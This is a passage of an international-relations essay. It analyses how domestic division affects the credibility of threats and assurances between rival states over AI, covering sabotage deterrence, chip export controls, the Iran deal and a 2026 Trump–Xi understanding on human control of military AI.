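People's opinions on the issue may matter as much as their party. Chaudoin (2012) told Americans that their leader had broken a trade agreement. Those who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little, and only those with no opinion on trade cared that the agreement had been broken. If the same holds for AI, a president's main audience for a threat about training limits would be people who are undecided about those limits. That audience will probably shrink as the subject becomes more familiar.

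### What an opposition party's reaction reveals

The second argument relies less on voters' dislike of inconsistency. Schultz models an opposition party that knows a good deal about the likely losses from a war and wants to win the next election. Such a party has little reason to help the government bluff. If the losses look small compared with what is at stake, it supports the government's threat so that the government cannot take sole credit for a success. If the losses look large or the war looks unpopular, it objects and hopes to benefit from the government's failure.

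A government that expects such an objection will make fewer empty threats, which Schultz calls the restraining effect. When a party that was free to object supports a threat instead, the threat becomes more believable than one from a government that silences its critics. Schultz calls this the confirmatory effect. Dissent can undermine a threat, as Wright argued, but he gave too little weight to these two effects.

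Schultz tested these ideas on about 1,800 crises between 1816 and 1984. He estimates that becoming a democracy makes a state a third to a half less likely to start a crisis by threatening force. When a democracy does start one, its target is roughly 30 percent less likely to respond with military action. He also looked at 56 attempts to deter an attack on an ally or another state the defender wanted to protect. Democracies generally did better than other states, especially when all the major opposition parties supported the threat.

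*The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser, 2012) re-examined the data sets that scholars most often use to show that democracies make more effective threats. It found the evidence surprisingly weak, partly because the data contain few successful democratic threats. The 56 deterrence cases are more relevant to B's problem because they allow a comparison between threats with and without opposition support, but each group contains few cases.

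Schultz's account also has a theoretical gap. An opposition party cannot move troops or revoke licences, so its statements are cheap talk. *Politics at the Water's Edge* (Ramsay 2004) explains why a rival might still believe them. In its model, the opposition publicly endorses the leader or declines to. A foreign rival then offers the leader's country a share of a disputed prize, and voters later choose between the leader and the opposition.

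The opposition would criticise every leader to win votes if only voters were listening, and endorse every leader to get the country a better offer if only the rival were listening, so neither audience would learn anything. When both are listening, an endorsement helps the country abroad but also helps the leader win re-election, so an opposition that cares about both outcomes will endorse only leaders who could fight a war at low cost. In one of Ramsay's numerical examples, an opposition that cares equally about the prize and about winning office endorses only the most capable 18 percent of leaders. The rival offers 33 percent of the prize after an endorsement and 18 percent without one.

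If the opposition cares too much about either office or the prize, its statements carry no information. The Truman administration evidently thought the Republicans' statements were informative. After the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, a presidential election year, the administration repeatedly sent Under-Secretary of State Robert Lovett to ask the advisers of Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate, for Dewey's endorsement.

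The Suez crisis of 1956 shows how a rival can read too much into domestic opposition to a threat. After Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal Company, Britain's Labour Party increasingly attacked the Conservative government's aggressive stance. Cairo Radio rebroadcast Labour speeches, and a poll found that only 37 percent of British voters favoured force. Ramsay reports that Nasser became more relaxed and less willing to give way. Britain invaded anyway, alongside France, and then had to withdraw. Labour's objections were good evidence that the government could not sustain a war, but they did not mean it was bluffing.

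### How far should an objection move B's estimate?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much B should read into A's domestic debate. Say that A is resolved if it would carry out its threat, and that B initially puts the chance of this at 0.4. B also thinks that A's opposition would back the threat with probability 0.8 if the government were resolved and 0.3 if it were not. If the opposition does back the threat, B's estimate becomes

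(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32 ÷ 0.50 = 0.64.

If the opposition objects, the estimate becomes

(0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.08 ÷ 0.50 = 0.16.

Now suppose the opposition objects to almost everything. It would back the threat with probability 0.1 if the government were resolved and 0.05 if it were not. An objection then lowers B's estimate only from 0.4 to 0.39. The table adds a third party, which almost always agrees with the government.

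| A's opposition | Chance it backs a resolved government | Chance it backs a bluff | B's estimate after support | B's estimate after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each threat separately | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Almost always objects | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Almost always agrees | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

B learns most when a party departs from its usual position. Support from the habitual critic raises the estimate to 0.57, and an objection from the habitual loyalist lowers it to 0.25. B learns almost nothing from the support of a party that is afraid to disagree, so a unanimous vote in an autocracy's legislature should barely change the estimate.

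These differences can change what B does. Suppose that B would gain 30 by exceeding the training limit if A did nothing, lose 50 if A carried out its threat, and neither gain nor lose by complying. B should then defy A only if it thinks the chance of punishment is below 0.375. B would comply at its initial estimate of 0.4. It would still comply after an objection from the habitual critic, which would leave its estimate just above 0.375, but an objection from the party that judges each case separately would lower the estimate enough for B to defy A.

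B could estimate the probabilities from each party's record: how often it supported past threats that the government carried out, and how often it supported those that the government dropped. B must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a second senator repeats the first one's talking points and B treats this as an independent objection, its estimate will fall from 0.16 to about 0.05 without good reason.

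### Division inside the government

The official in A's commerce ministry may matter more to B than the opposition leader does. In his Duke University doctoral dissertation, *Tough Talk, Cheap Talk, and Babbling* (2008), Fehrs examines why rivals attack some democracies and not others. He argues that a divided government struggles to show what it cares about, fails to act decisively and may look weak.

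Fehrs collected 704 observations of democracies in territorial disputes. He scored each government from −2 to 2 on its unity and on its hawkishness, meaning its preference for a hard line over negotiation. The scores reflect how the government appeared at the time. He then recorded whether the other side started a war or a lesser military confrontation.

| Type of government | Observations | Target of a war | Target of any militarised dispute |
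|---|---|---|---|
| Divided doves | 67 | 4 (6%) | 14 (21%) |
| Divided hawks | 211 | 6 (3%) | 37 (18%) |
| Unified doves | 84 | 1 (1%) | 4 (5%) |
| Unified hawks | 342 | 0 | 44 (13%) |

Ten of the eleven wars began under divided governments, although such governments account for only 278 of the observations. After allowing for military strength, alliances and other factors, Fehrs estimates that a moderately unified government faces an 85 percent lower risk of war than a moderately divided one, and a 33 percent lower risk of a militarised dispute. The dispute estimate is more trustworthy because it is based on 99 disputes rather than 11 wars. Unified doves faced fewer disputes than unified hawks, so governments could avoid disputes without looking tough.

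He also traced the decisions behind eight cases, including the North Korean invasion of South Korea in 1950. The US State Department considered South Korea important, but the military wanted to leave. The last American troops left in 1949, and Congress at first refused the aid that Secretary of State Dean Acheson requested. In January 1950, Acheson left South Korea out when he described America's defence line in Asia. A month earlier, the British War Office had wondered in an assessment whether the United States had a policy on South Korea at all.

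In 1949, Stalin twice rejected Kim Il-sung's plan to invade South Korea, partly because he feared American intervention. He changed his mind in early 1950 after receiving intelligence that the Americans would stay out, and said that the "prevailing mood" in the United States was not to interfere. American forces entered the war within days of the invasion.

Two facts make Korea less clear as evidence about division. The communist victory in China had made Chinese troops available, which gave Stalin another reason to agree to the attack. A National Security Council paper of December 1949 had also left South Korea out of the American defence line, so Stalin may have understood American policy correctly. President Truman changed the policy after the attack. B should therefore ask what A would do once defied, as well as what A's officials think beforehand.

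When Egypt attacked Israel in the October War of 1973, the Israeli government was hawkish but split over the future of the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured from Egypt in 1967. Its ministers could not agree on what to offer, so they had kept the territory and avoided serious negotiation. President Anwar Sadat had concluded that diplomacy would fail but that military pressure would bring concessions. According to Fehrs, Sadat did not realise that Israel's inflexibility came from its internal disagreement. A split cabinet can look stubborn from outside even when few of its members would choose the policy they jointly defend.

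Pakistan made a different calculation before the Kargil War of 1999, when India had a lame-duck coalition government under Atal Bihari Vajpayee. Pakistani leaders expected India either to respond too weakly, which would let them keep the territory they seized in Kashmir, or to overreact, which would bring in foreign mediators. A coalition can still be credible when its members agree. Yitzhak Rabin's Israeli coalition of 1992 was united on seeking peace, and leaders across the Arab world took its offers seriously.

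Fehrs found that challengers usually ignored opposition parties, except near elections. Stalin paid more attention to Acheson than to the Republicans, who were generally more hawkish but were also campaigning for the 1950 midterms. This finding is in tension with Schultz's argument, though he studied threats that democracies make, while Fehrs studied attacks on them. The Falklands War suggests one way both could be right. In early 1982, Britain was negotiating half-heartedly with Argentina over the islands and decided to withdraw a naval ship from the area. The day after Argentina invaded in April, the Labour leader, Michael Foot, demanded that the government act. His support could have strengthened a British threat in March, but the government had not made a clear one.

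A does not need to silence its officials. Fehrs notes that ministers can argue in private, or even disagree openly about details, as long as they share a general approach. He also describes how Jawaharlal Nehru's dominance of Indian foreign policy discouraged subordinates from giving him realistic assessments of relations with China before India's disastrous 1962 war.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

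In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that major powers may soon deter one another from trying to build superintelligence alone, because each could sabotage the other's project. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The three say they are not advocating such attacks, but describing a standoff that existing capabilities and incentives already make likely and suggesting how to keep it stable.

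*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what this kind of deterrence would require. A must tell B which activities would trigger sabotage, be able to detect them, and have the means and the will to respond. Security at the AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the technology, yet weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage the projects. It is also unclear whether governments would develop the tools in time, or whether sabotage would work more than once.

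All of these conditions have to hold. Suppose B thinks there is an 80 percent chance that A would notice its project, a 75 percent chance that A could then stop it, and a 60 percent chance that A's president would give the order. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, B puts the chance of sabotage at 36 percent. With the gains and losses in the earlier example, B would go ahead. Support from A's opposition might raise the third figure to 80 percent and the total to 48 percent, enough to deter B. But even complete political unity could not raise the total above 60 percent, because unity doesn't help A find the project or break into it.

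The president's willingness to act would also depend on the method of attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race, partly because deterrence would slow both sides down. But it warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage infeasible. A would then have to rely on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A president who would approve an untraceable cyberattack might well refuse to bomb a nuclear power, and B would know this.

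Fearon, the theorist of audience costs, doubts that nuclear states can be coerced at all. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a nuclear state could answer any threat over a sufficiently important matter by raising the risk of nuclear war. He also expects nuclear deterrence to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. If deterrence does survive, the case for sabotage is weaker. Karl Mueller in effect replies, in the same collection, that leaders who are convinced a rival's AI will soon make their country defenceless may attack even if Fearon is right.

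A's internal divisions are especially hard to judge when the threatened action is secret. Voters can't punish a president for abandoning a threat they never heard about. American presidents must tell some members of Congress from both parties about covert operations, but those members generally can't discuss them in public, so the opposition members who know about the operation can't openly confirm the threat. If A makes the threat publicly instead, B has time to protect its data centres.

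B's divisions matter too. If one of B's companies crosses the line without its government's knowledge, the government may be unable to comply before A acts. And B's leaders will restrain the company only if they believe A would leave their permitted projects alone. A's growing stock of sabotage tools makes that harder to believe, which is the assurance dilemma again.

### Threatening to tighten chip controls

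The United States could tighten chip controls much more easily than it could carry out an attack, because it would need only a regulation, but it could also reverse the decision more easily. In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July, during trade talks, it told Nvidia it would grant the licences. In December, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200. A Chinese analyst could read these decisions as a threat that collapsed, as concessions in a larger bargain, or as a victory for officials who had wanted the sales all along.

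These readings lead to different predictions. If Washington traded the controls for something it wanted, it might well impose them again the next time it needs leverage. If the officials who favour sales have won the argument, a new threat is less credible while they remain influential. Bessent's disagreements with the Commerce Department suggest that officials have kept arguing over chip limits.

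The earlier table suggests whose statements are the best evidence of what the government will do. A chip maker will nearly always object to losing customers, so its complaints reveal little about whether the government will act. Much better evidence is a shift to supporting a ban by an official who has consistently defended sales. The Commerce Department's position matters more because the department writes and enforces the export rules as well as taking part in the argument over them. Beijing would learn more from a draft rule with a starting date, or a halt in new licences, than from another speech.

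Voters may do little to hold a president to this kind of threat. *Trade Rage* describes an experiment in which a president threatened a country with tariffs and then either imposed them or backed down. Americans disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down. The result may apply only partly to chip controls, which also involve national security, where voters may be less forgiving. But it gives Beijing reason to doubt that a president who publicly threatened new controls would lose much support by dropping them.

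Congress could make the threat firmer by passing a law that tightened controls automatically unless the president certified that China had stayed below an agreed training limit. Officials who favoured sales could then no longer block the controls by delaying a decision. The president could still certify this falsely, but would have to do so openly.

### When rivals treat a company's words as the state's

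AI companies also speak about national strategy, and foreign governments may take their statements as official, just as Chinese military writers counted DeepMind's abilities as American power. The mistake is understandable, since the leaders of American AI companies often meet senior officials. Outsiders may also take the government's silence about a company's statement as approval. An analyst in China, where the state directs AI development more closely, may assume that the American government does the same.

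Suppose a Chinese analyst puts the chance that Washington is planning tighter chip controls at 0.4, and then an American chief executive publishes an essay calling for them. If the executive would have published it with probability 0.7 when the government had such plans and 0.6 when it did not, Bayes' rule raises the estimate only to 0.44. If American companies published such essays only with official approval, the probability of seeing the essay when the government had no such plans might be 0.1, and the estimate would rise to 0.82. An analyst who wrongly assumes that companies need approval will therefore mistake what may be one executive's opinion for a government threat.

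The opposite mistake is also possible. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might doubt whether the US government could control and use an AGI built by an American company. They would then have less reason to fear American threats that depended on the AGI, and they might give less weight to an American promise of restraint, since the company could ignore it. So they could blame the US government for a company's threat and still doubt that the government could make the company keep a promise.

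The US government can reduce this confusion by quickly stating whether it shares a company's position, preferably through the official who would have to carry it out. Trump's quick rejection of Amodei's proposed slowdown reduced the confusion, but it left open whether he shared Amodei's wish to keep limiting chip sales to China. To find out, a Chinese analyst would have to check which licences the Commerce Department was granting.

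## Giving an assurance that a successor or rival faction will keep

Unlike a threat, which has served its purpose once government B gives way, an assurance has to hold for as long as B keeps complying. If B's developers agree to stay below a training limit until 2032, they depend on A's current president, on whoever governs A in 2032, and on every agency, legislature and company in A that could punish or exploit them in the meantime.

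A coercive assurance is a promise not to carry out a threat if the target complies, such as "Stay below the limit and we won't cut off your chips." A reassurance, such as "We won't use our AI to attack you," needs no threat. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) studies coercive assurances, while Patell and Guest study reassurance. Division within the party making the promise can undermine both.

### Why compliance might not end the punishment

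The previous section's example of a law that would tighten chip controls automatically unless the president certified China's compliance illustrates the assurance dilemma. The law would make the threat firmer, but it would also let a hostile president keep the controls in force by refusing to certify, even if China had complied.

Pauly argues that a target may expect punishment whatever it does, because the same punishment often backs several demands. South Africa's leaders saw little point in a nuclear concession while Congress was punishing them for apartheid. The remedy is to give each demand its own punishment, so that a partial concession brings partial relief. Other states or factions may also be able to punish the target independently, so the coercer has to show that it can control them. Finally, a concession can reveal something the coercer didn't know, such as a secret laboratory,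 and so lead to another demand. Before Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, Britain and the United States privately showed it intelligence from inside A. Q. Khan's black-market nuclear network, so Libya knew that a confession would tell them little new.

An American promise to lift chip controls is harder to believe because the controls serve several purposes. Suppose they are meant to enforce a training cap, punish the copying of American models and preserve a military lead. A Chinese cap would then remove only one of the three reasons for keeping them. Washington could make a more believable offer by naming the controls it would lift in return for the cap and those it would keep regardless.

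Pauly found that US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances. When someone asked a senior Bush administration official what Iran should learn from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the official replied, "Take a number." Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work that year without any assurance, so a severe enough threat can achieve something by itself. But the concession was only partial, as Iran moved to work it could more easily deny, and its leaders began looking for an assurance.

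### The Iran agreement and its reversal

In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme and accept closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Pauly attributes the agreement partly to the Obama administration's efforts to deal with division on its own side. The administration made clear that it was negotiating over the nuclear programme and not over Iran's missiles or foreign policy, and Iran secured the separation of sanctions that had mixed these issues. The administration also helped shape a law that limited how far Congress could interfere with the relief. Israel, which was not a party, could have wrecked the agreement by attacking. Iran entered negotiations only once an Israeli attack no longer seemed credible, which is hard to explain if credible threats alone make targets give way.

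These steps dealt with the people who could spoil the agreement in 2015, but they did not bind the next president. The agreement was a political commitment rather than a treaty, and American sanctions relief depended on waivers that the president had to keep renewing. During the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that a future president could revoke the deal. Donald Trump campaigned against it, and in May 2018 he withdrew and began restoring sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the nuclear limits. Iran began to exceed those limits about a year later.

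The agreement did contain an automatic penalty. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Patell and Guest treat this "snapback" as a precedent for self-enforcing promises. But the sanctions it restored were on Iran, so Iran would have risked more punishment if it had used the procedure to complain about the American withdrawal.

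In 2015, Iranian officials should have expected that a new president could reverse the American promise of sanctions relief after taking office in January 2017. That risk was not necessarily a reason to refuse the deal. Iran got more than two years of relief, and it could rebuild much of what it gave up, such as its stock of enriched uranium. A party can accept a less durable assurance if it can take back its own side of the bargain.

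### Does a record of restraint help?

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested whether people believe a powerful rival that has kept its word before in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. In March 2018 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans, who played policy advisers in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatened to harass American forces in the East China Sea if the United States refused, and offered peaceful relations if it agreed.

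The story varied at random in whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and in whether China had honoured a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands or pressed Vietnam for further concessions. Respondents rated how likely China was to challenge American forces after a refusal and after a concession. They also chose how firmly to resist, on a four-point scale from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. The table gives the estimated effect of each change, controlling for the other and for respondents' backgrounds.

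| Change in the story | Belief in China's threat (0 to 4) | Belief in China's assurance (0 to 4) | Resolve to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger in the region | +0.45 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | −0.07 (not statistically clear) | +0.35 | −0.25 |

Greater power made the threat more believable and the assurance less so, as the assurance dilemma predicts. The effect on the threat was about twice as large, so a stronger China still got its way more easily. Cebul and colleagues caution that more power could have the opposite result if everyone already believed the threat, because it would then mainly add suspicion. A record of restraint made the assurance more believable without clearly weakening the threat, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

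These effects are real but modest. In the simplest comparison, China's good record raised average belief in its assurance from 1.72 to 2.06, still only about the middle of the scale. The record explained about 2 percent of the variation in the answers. The respondents were ordinary citizens considering a single hypothetical dispute. The experiment did not vary whether China had changed leaders since its deal with Vietnam, so it cannot show whether a successor would benefit from that record.

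Some of the benefit probably passes to successors. Cebul and colleagues cite research finding that reputations attach more to leaders who dominate an area of policy, but can outlast an administration. Their own example, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, is less encouraging. After defeating Austria and France, he took no Austrian territory and built a network of treaties to show that Germany wanted nothing more. This policy helped prevent an alliance between France and Russia for decades, but his successors undermined it.

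### Why growing power spoils reassurance

A record of restraint is less reassuring if the state had little choice. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) explains that a rising state with hostile plans has a strong reason to cooperate while it is weak, because revealing those plans would lead others to block its rise. A rising state with peaceful plans would cooperate too, so others learn little from cooperation. The two kinds of state may behave differently only once they are too strong to stop.

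Growing power makes a state's threats more credible, even though it makes its reassurances less credible. A rising state that cares little about a dispute can back down and wait until it is stronger. If it makes a costly threat anyway, it probably cares about the outcome, and it will be more willing to fight as its power grows.

Yoder applies this to American views of China in the early 2000s. China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but some observers pointed out that a China that did want this would have cooperated just as much to protect its economic growth. An American government that behaved well while its lead in AI was small would face the same suspicion. The experiment's story about Vietnam suggests a better way to build a reputation, because China was much stronger than Vietnam and could have pressed for more. Likewise, B would learn more from how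 A treats small countries that already depend on its chips and AI models than from how A treats an equal.

Reassuring a rival can also leave a sincere government worse off. A government that means to carry out a threat can make it hard to back down with little harm to itself. But one that cuts its forces to reassure a rival is more exposed to others, and one that caps its training runs may fall behind a country that has not signed the agreement. Sincere governments may therefore send only weak signals of reassurance, which insincere ones can easily copy.

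B may also misread what a signal is about. If A caps its training runs because it fears losing control of its own models, the cap is evidence that A takes accidents seriously, but not strong evidence that A would refrain from using a safe model against B.

Making a commitment publicly adds less credibility to an assurance than to a threat. Voters may not mind a leader who breaks a promise to a rival, especially if the breach seems to help their own country. The experiments that Yoder reviews found that audience costs were either smaller for assurances than for threats or absent. Patell and Guest cite an experiment in which audience costs did make assurances credible, so the effect is probably small rather than zero. Public promises are even less likely to bind a successor, who never made them. Trump had told voters that the Iran agreement was a bad deal, so he was more likely to disappoint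 his supporters by keeping it than by breaking it.

### Hawks, doves and the next election

If voters won't hold a successor to a promise, it matters whether the successor would want to keep it anyway. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models two states that do not know whether they can trust each other to cooperate. One state has a government and an opposition, and its voters know which party is more hawkish on average. The states interact once, the voters choose a party, and the states interact again.

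When trust is low but continued conflict is costly, a moderate from the more hawkish party is the leader most likely to start cooperating. A dovish leader is better at getting the other state to cooperate in the short run, but cooperation is most likely to last if a hawk began it.

A hawk's agreement may be more likely than a dove's to survive an election because a dovish opposition is more likely to keep it. Suppose the opposition has an even chance of winning the next election, a dovish opposition would keep a hawk's agreement with probability 0.9, and a hawkish opposition would keep a dove's with probability 0.4. If each side always keeps its own agreement, the hawk's survives the election with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and the dove's with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. Richard Nixon, a longstanding anti-communist, went to China in 1972, and Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, established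 full diplomatic relations with China in 1979.

By this reasoning, a training cap that Trump signed could be safer from his successors than the same cap signed by a Democrat who had campaigned for it. But a foreign rival may suspect that an old opponent's friendly offer is a trick, so it may be least inclined to believe the leader whose promise would last longest at home. American opinion on AI also does not divide neatly by party, and a Republican who thought Trump had given away the country's lead might be quicker to repeal his cap than any Democrat.

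### How long a promise survives

Suppose B thinks there is a 90 percent chance that A's government is sincere and a 15 percent chance each year that a successor who would renege takes power. The chance that the promise survives five years is then 0.9 × 0.85⁵, or about 40 percent. Cutting the yearly risk to 5 percent raises this to 0.9 × 0.95⁵, or about 70 percent.

| Years | Sincere with probability 0.9, yearly risk 15% | Certainly sincere, yearly risk 15% | Sincere with probability 0.9, yearly risk 5% |
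|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Even if A could prove its sincerity beyond doubt, the five-year figure would rise only from 0.40 to 0.44. Once B mostly believes the present government, A gains far more by making the promise hard for the next government to break than by offering more proof of its sincerity. Factions lower the figure further. An independent 5 percent yearly chance that one of A's companies breaks the limit would reduce the figure from 0.40 to 0.31.

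A yearly risk of 15 percent compounds to 48 percent over a four-year presidential term, which is plausible if the parties disagree about the promise. But the risk is uneven over time. Suppose that A will certainly have the same president until January 2029 and that the next one would renege with probability 0.4. A promise made in March 2027 might then have a 0.9 chance of lasting until the inauguration and a 0.54 chance of lasting beyond it. B might prefer a promise that expires in December 2028, followed by new talks. A promise that short suits a pause in training better than the destruction of chips, because B can end a pause but can't undo the destruction.

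### Restraint when one side is far ahead

A promise is hardest to believe when it comes from a government that expects to become too powerful to punish. Patell and Guest consider an America on course for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way across every kind of power and keep that position indefinitely. They stress that AI may never make this possible. But a rival that feared this outcome might attack first, so in their appendix they ask what signal could persuade the rival to wait.

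In this game, A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first sends a signal that lowers its own payoff by *m*. B then decides whether to attack. If there is a war, each side loses *c*. If B waits, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it against B. If A uses it, B loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is greater than *c*, while an aggressive A gains *V*<sub>D</sub> and a restrained A gains nothing. If A holds back, both sides get zero, apart from whatever A lost by signaling.

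Suppose *c* is 20 and *V*<sub>D</sub> is 100. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid war. An aggressive government would accept up to 120, because a successful deception would avoid a loss of 20 and bring a gain of 100. The aggressive government would therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would, so accepting it can't show which type a government is. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

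Tied hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100, because even an aggressive A then does better by holding back. B learns nothing about A's intentions but no longer needs to know them. A reducible cost, such as a deposit of at least 100 in escrow, has the same effect. Tied hands do reveal A's intentions in an unusual case described in the appendix, where an aggressive government fears an unused lead more than war and so would rather fight than make a promise it couldn't profitably break.

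The appendix then adds a probability *p* that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains the advantage. B's expected loss from waiting becomes *p* × *V*<sub>B</sub>, so B waits only if *p* is no greater than *c* ÷ *V*<sub>B</sub>. If *V*<sub>B</sub> is 200, the limit is 10 percent. The cumulative chance of such a turn would pass this limit in about eight months if the yearly risk were 15 percent, and in just over two years if it were 5 percent.

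Patell and Guest present a type shift as one way tied hands can fail. But a penalty of 100 would restrain a newly aggressive government as well as one that had been aggressive from the start, unless the successor values the prize at more than 100 or the penalty falls mainly on the leader who made the promise. An audience cost often falls mainly on that leader, whereas the state loses a deposit whoever is in office.

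B can use the same formula for a smaller bargain, such as a training cap. In that case, *c* is what B loses by refusing the deal and continuing to race, and *V*<sub>B</sub> is what it loses by accepting and being cheated. If being cheated is three times as bad as refusing, B can tolerate up to a 33 percent chance of a breach. It would accept the five-year promise with a 70 percent chance of survival and reject the one with a 40 percent chance.

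### Giving successors and factions less power to break a promise

Patell and Guest also propose practical measures, some of which deal with division better than others. Regular diplomacy can show B early that A's aims are changing, but it can't prevent the change. Appointing officials with a history of restraint may reassure B about the present government, but a new president can replace them.

The US government could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specifications, the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave. A successor could rewrite them, and AI systems do not always follow them. But if any change required a public procedure, B would at least get some warning.

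A stronger measure would give Congress more say before a first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Division would then help A, because the president's opponents in Congress could help block a breach by this president or a later one.

Presidents have often found ways around such limits. The Obama administration said its 2011 air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities" under the existing law, and the Trump administration said it needed no congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A bill introduced in 2014 would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and end within a day. Exceptions in the rules on covert action could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely, so Patell and Guest suggest fixed deadlines for notifying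 Congress.

Their most ambitious idea is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make aggression impossible or extremely difficult instead of merely penalizing it. A might ensure that its AI systems could not design decisive weapons, or would refuse to do so even on official orders. A complete guarantee would solve the problem of division, since neither a successor nor a faction could break the promise.

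However, A is far from being able to give a complete guarantee. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse prohibited requests. B would also need to confirm that the systems it knew about were safe and that A had no secret ones. An AI system that couldn't design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that led to them, or help build a successor without the restriction. If A did make a restriction permanent, no later government could correct a mistake in it.

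Patell and Guest describe three other mechanisms as speculative:

- **Escrow.** A could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If A broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This avoids the problem of when to return the deposit, since A can use the chips throughout. But AI might make A so rich that it would no longer care about losing them, or so strong that it could take them back.
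- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up a large part of A's arsenal, and neither side could be able to fool them about whether an attack had occurred. A simpler version would disable a missile that entered a particular country's airspace.
- **Automatic degradation.** A system would lock or destroy valuable American assets if it detected an American first strike, for instance by cutting power to military data centres. A false alarm, or an enemy who forged the evidence, could do enormous damage.

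The locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation are a partial precedent for active shields. They restrain an individual officer but not the government that holds the codes, so they protect against a faction but not a successor. Escrow has the opposite weakness, because losing national assets could deter a future president but might not matter to the head of an AI company unless the chips belonged to that company.

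| Measure | Does it restrain a successor? | Does it restrain a rival faction? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | No, but it may give warning | No |
| Restrained appointees | No | Only in the agencies they run |
| Model specifications | Only while they are hard to change | Partly, if the faction must use those models |
| Consent of Congress | Yes, until it is repealed or evaded | Partly, but not a private company |
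| Escrow | Yes, if the deposit outweighs the prize | Only if the faction would lose by it |
| Active shields | Yes, for the weapons that have them | Yes, for the same weapons |
| Automatic degradation | Yes, if the loss outweighs the prize | Only if the faction would lose by it |
| Foreclosure guarantee | Yes, if it is complete | Yes, if it is complete |

No single practical measure is likely to be enough, but several together might be. The three speculative mechanisms would need new technology and political consent. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

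### Grading the Trump–Xi understanding

The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is a much more modest assurance. No written statement after the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made it public in a television interview the next day.

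Without a text, it is hard to say what the two presidents promised. In remarks quoted by The Straits Times, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A drone that chose a single target by itself might violate the first version but not the other two. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports for The Epoch Times that Trump spoke more loosely of "joint guardrails".

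Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a different account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This aim is broader than Bessent's but includes no specific rule for military operations. TechRadar notes that the governments still have to decide which actions count as major and how much human participation is enough.

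Biden and Xi made a more specific statement in November 2024. The White House published a sentence affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's official summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. That statement didn't provide for inspections or penalties either, and Biden had only two months left in office. But it covered one identifiable decision, and both governments put it in writing. Trump and Xi have since returned to the subject, which suggests that the general idea has survived a change of president, though in a vaguer form.

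The 2026 understanding also does little to restrain the armed forces, which would have to carry it out. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. The analyst Kitsch Liao told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. Liao warned that, without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Humans could then have little control over attacks even if they approved each one.

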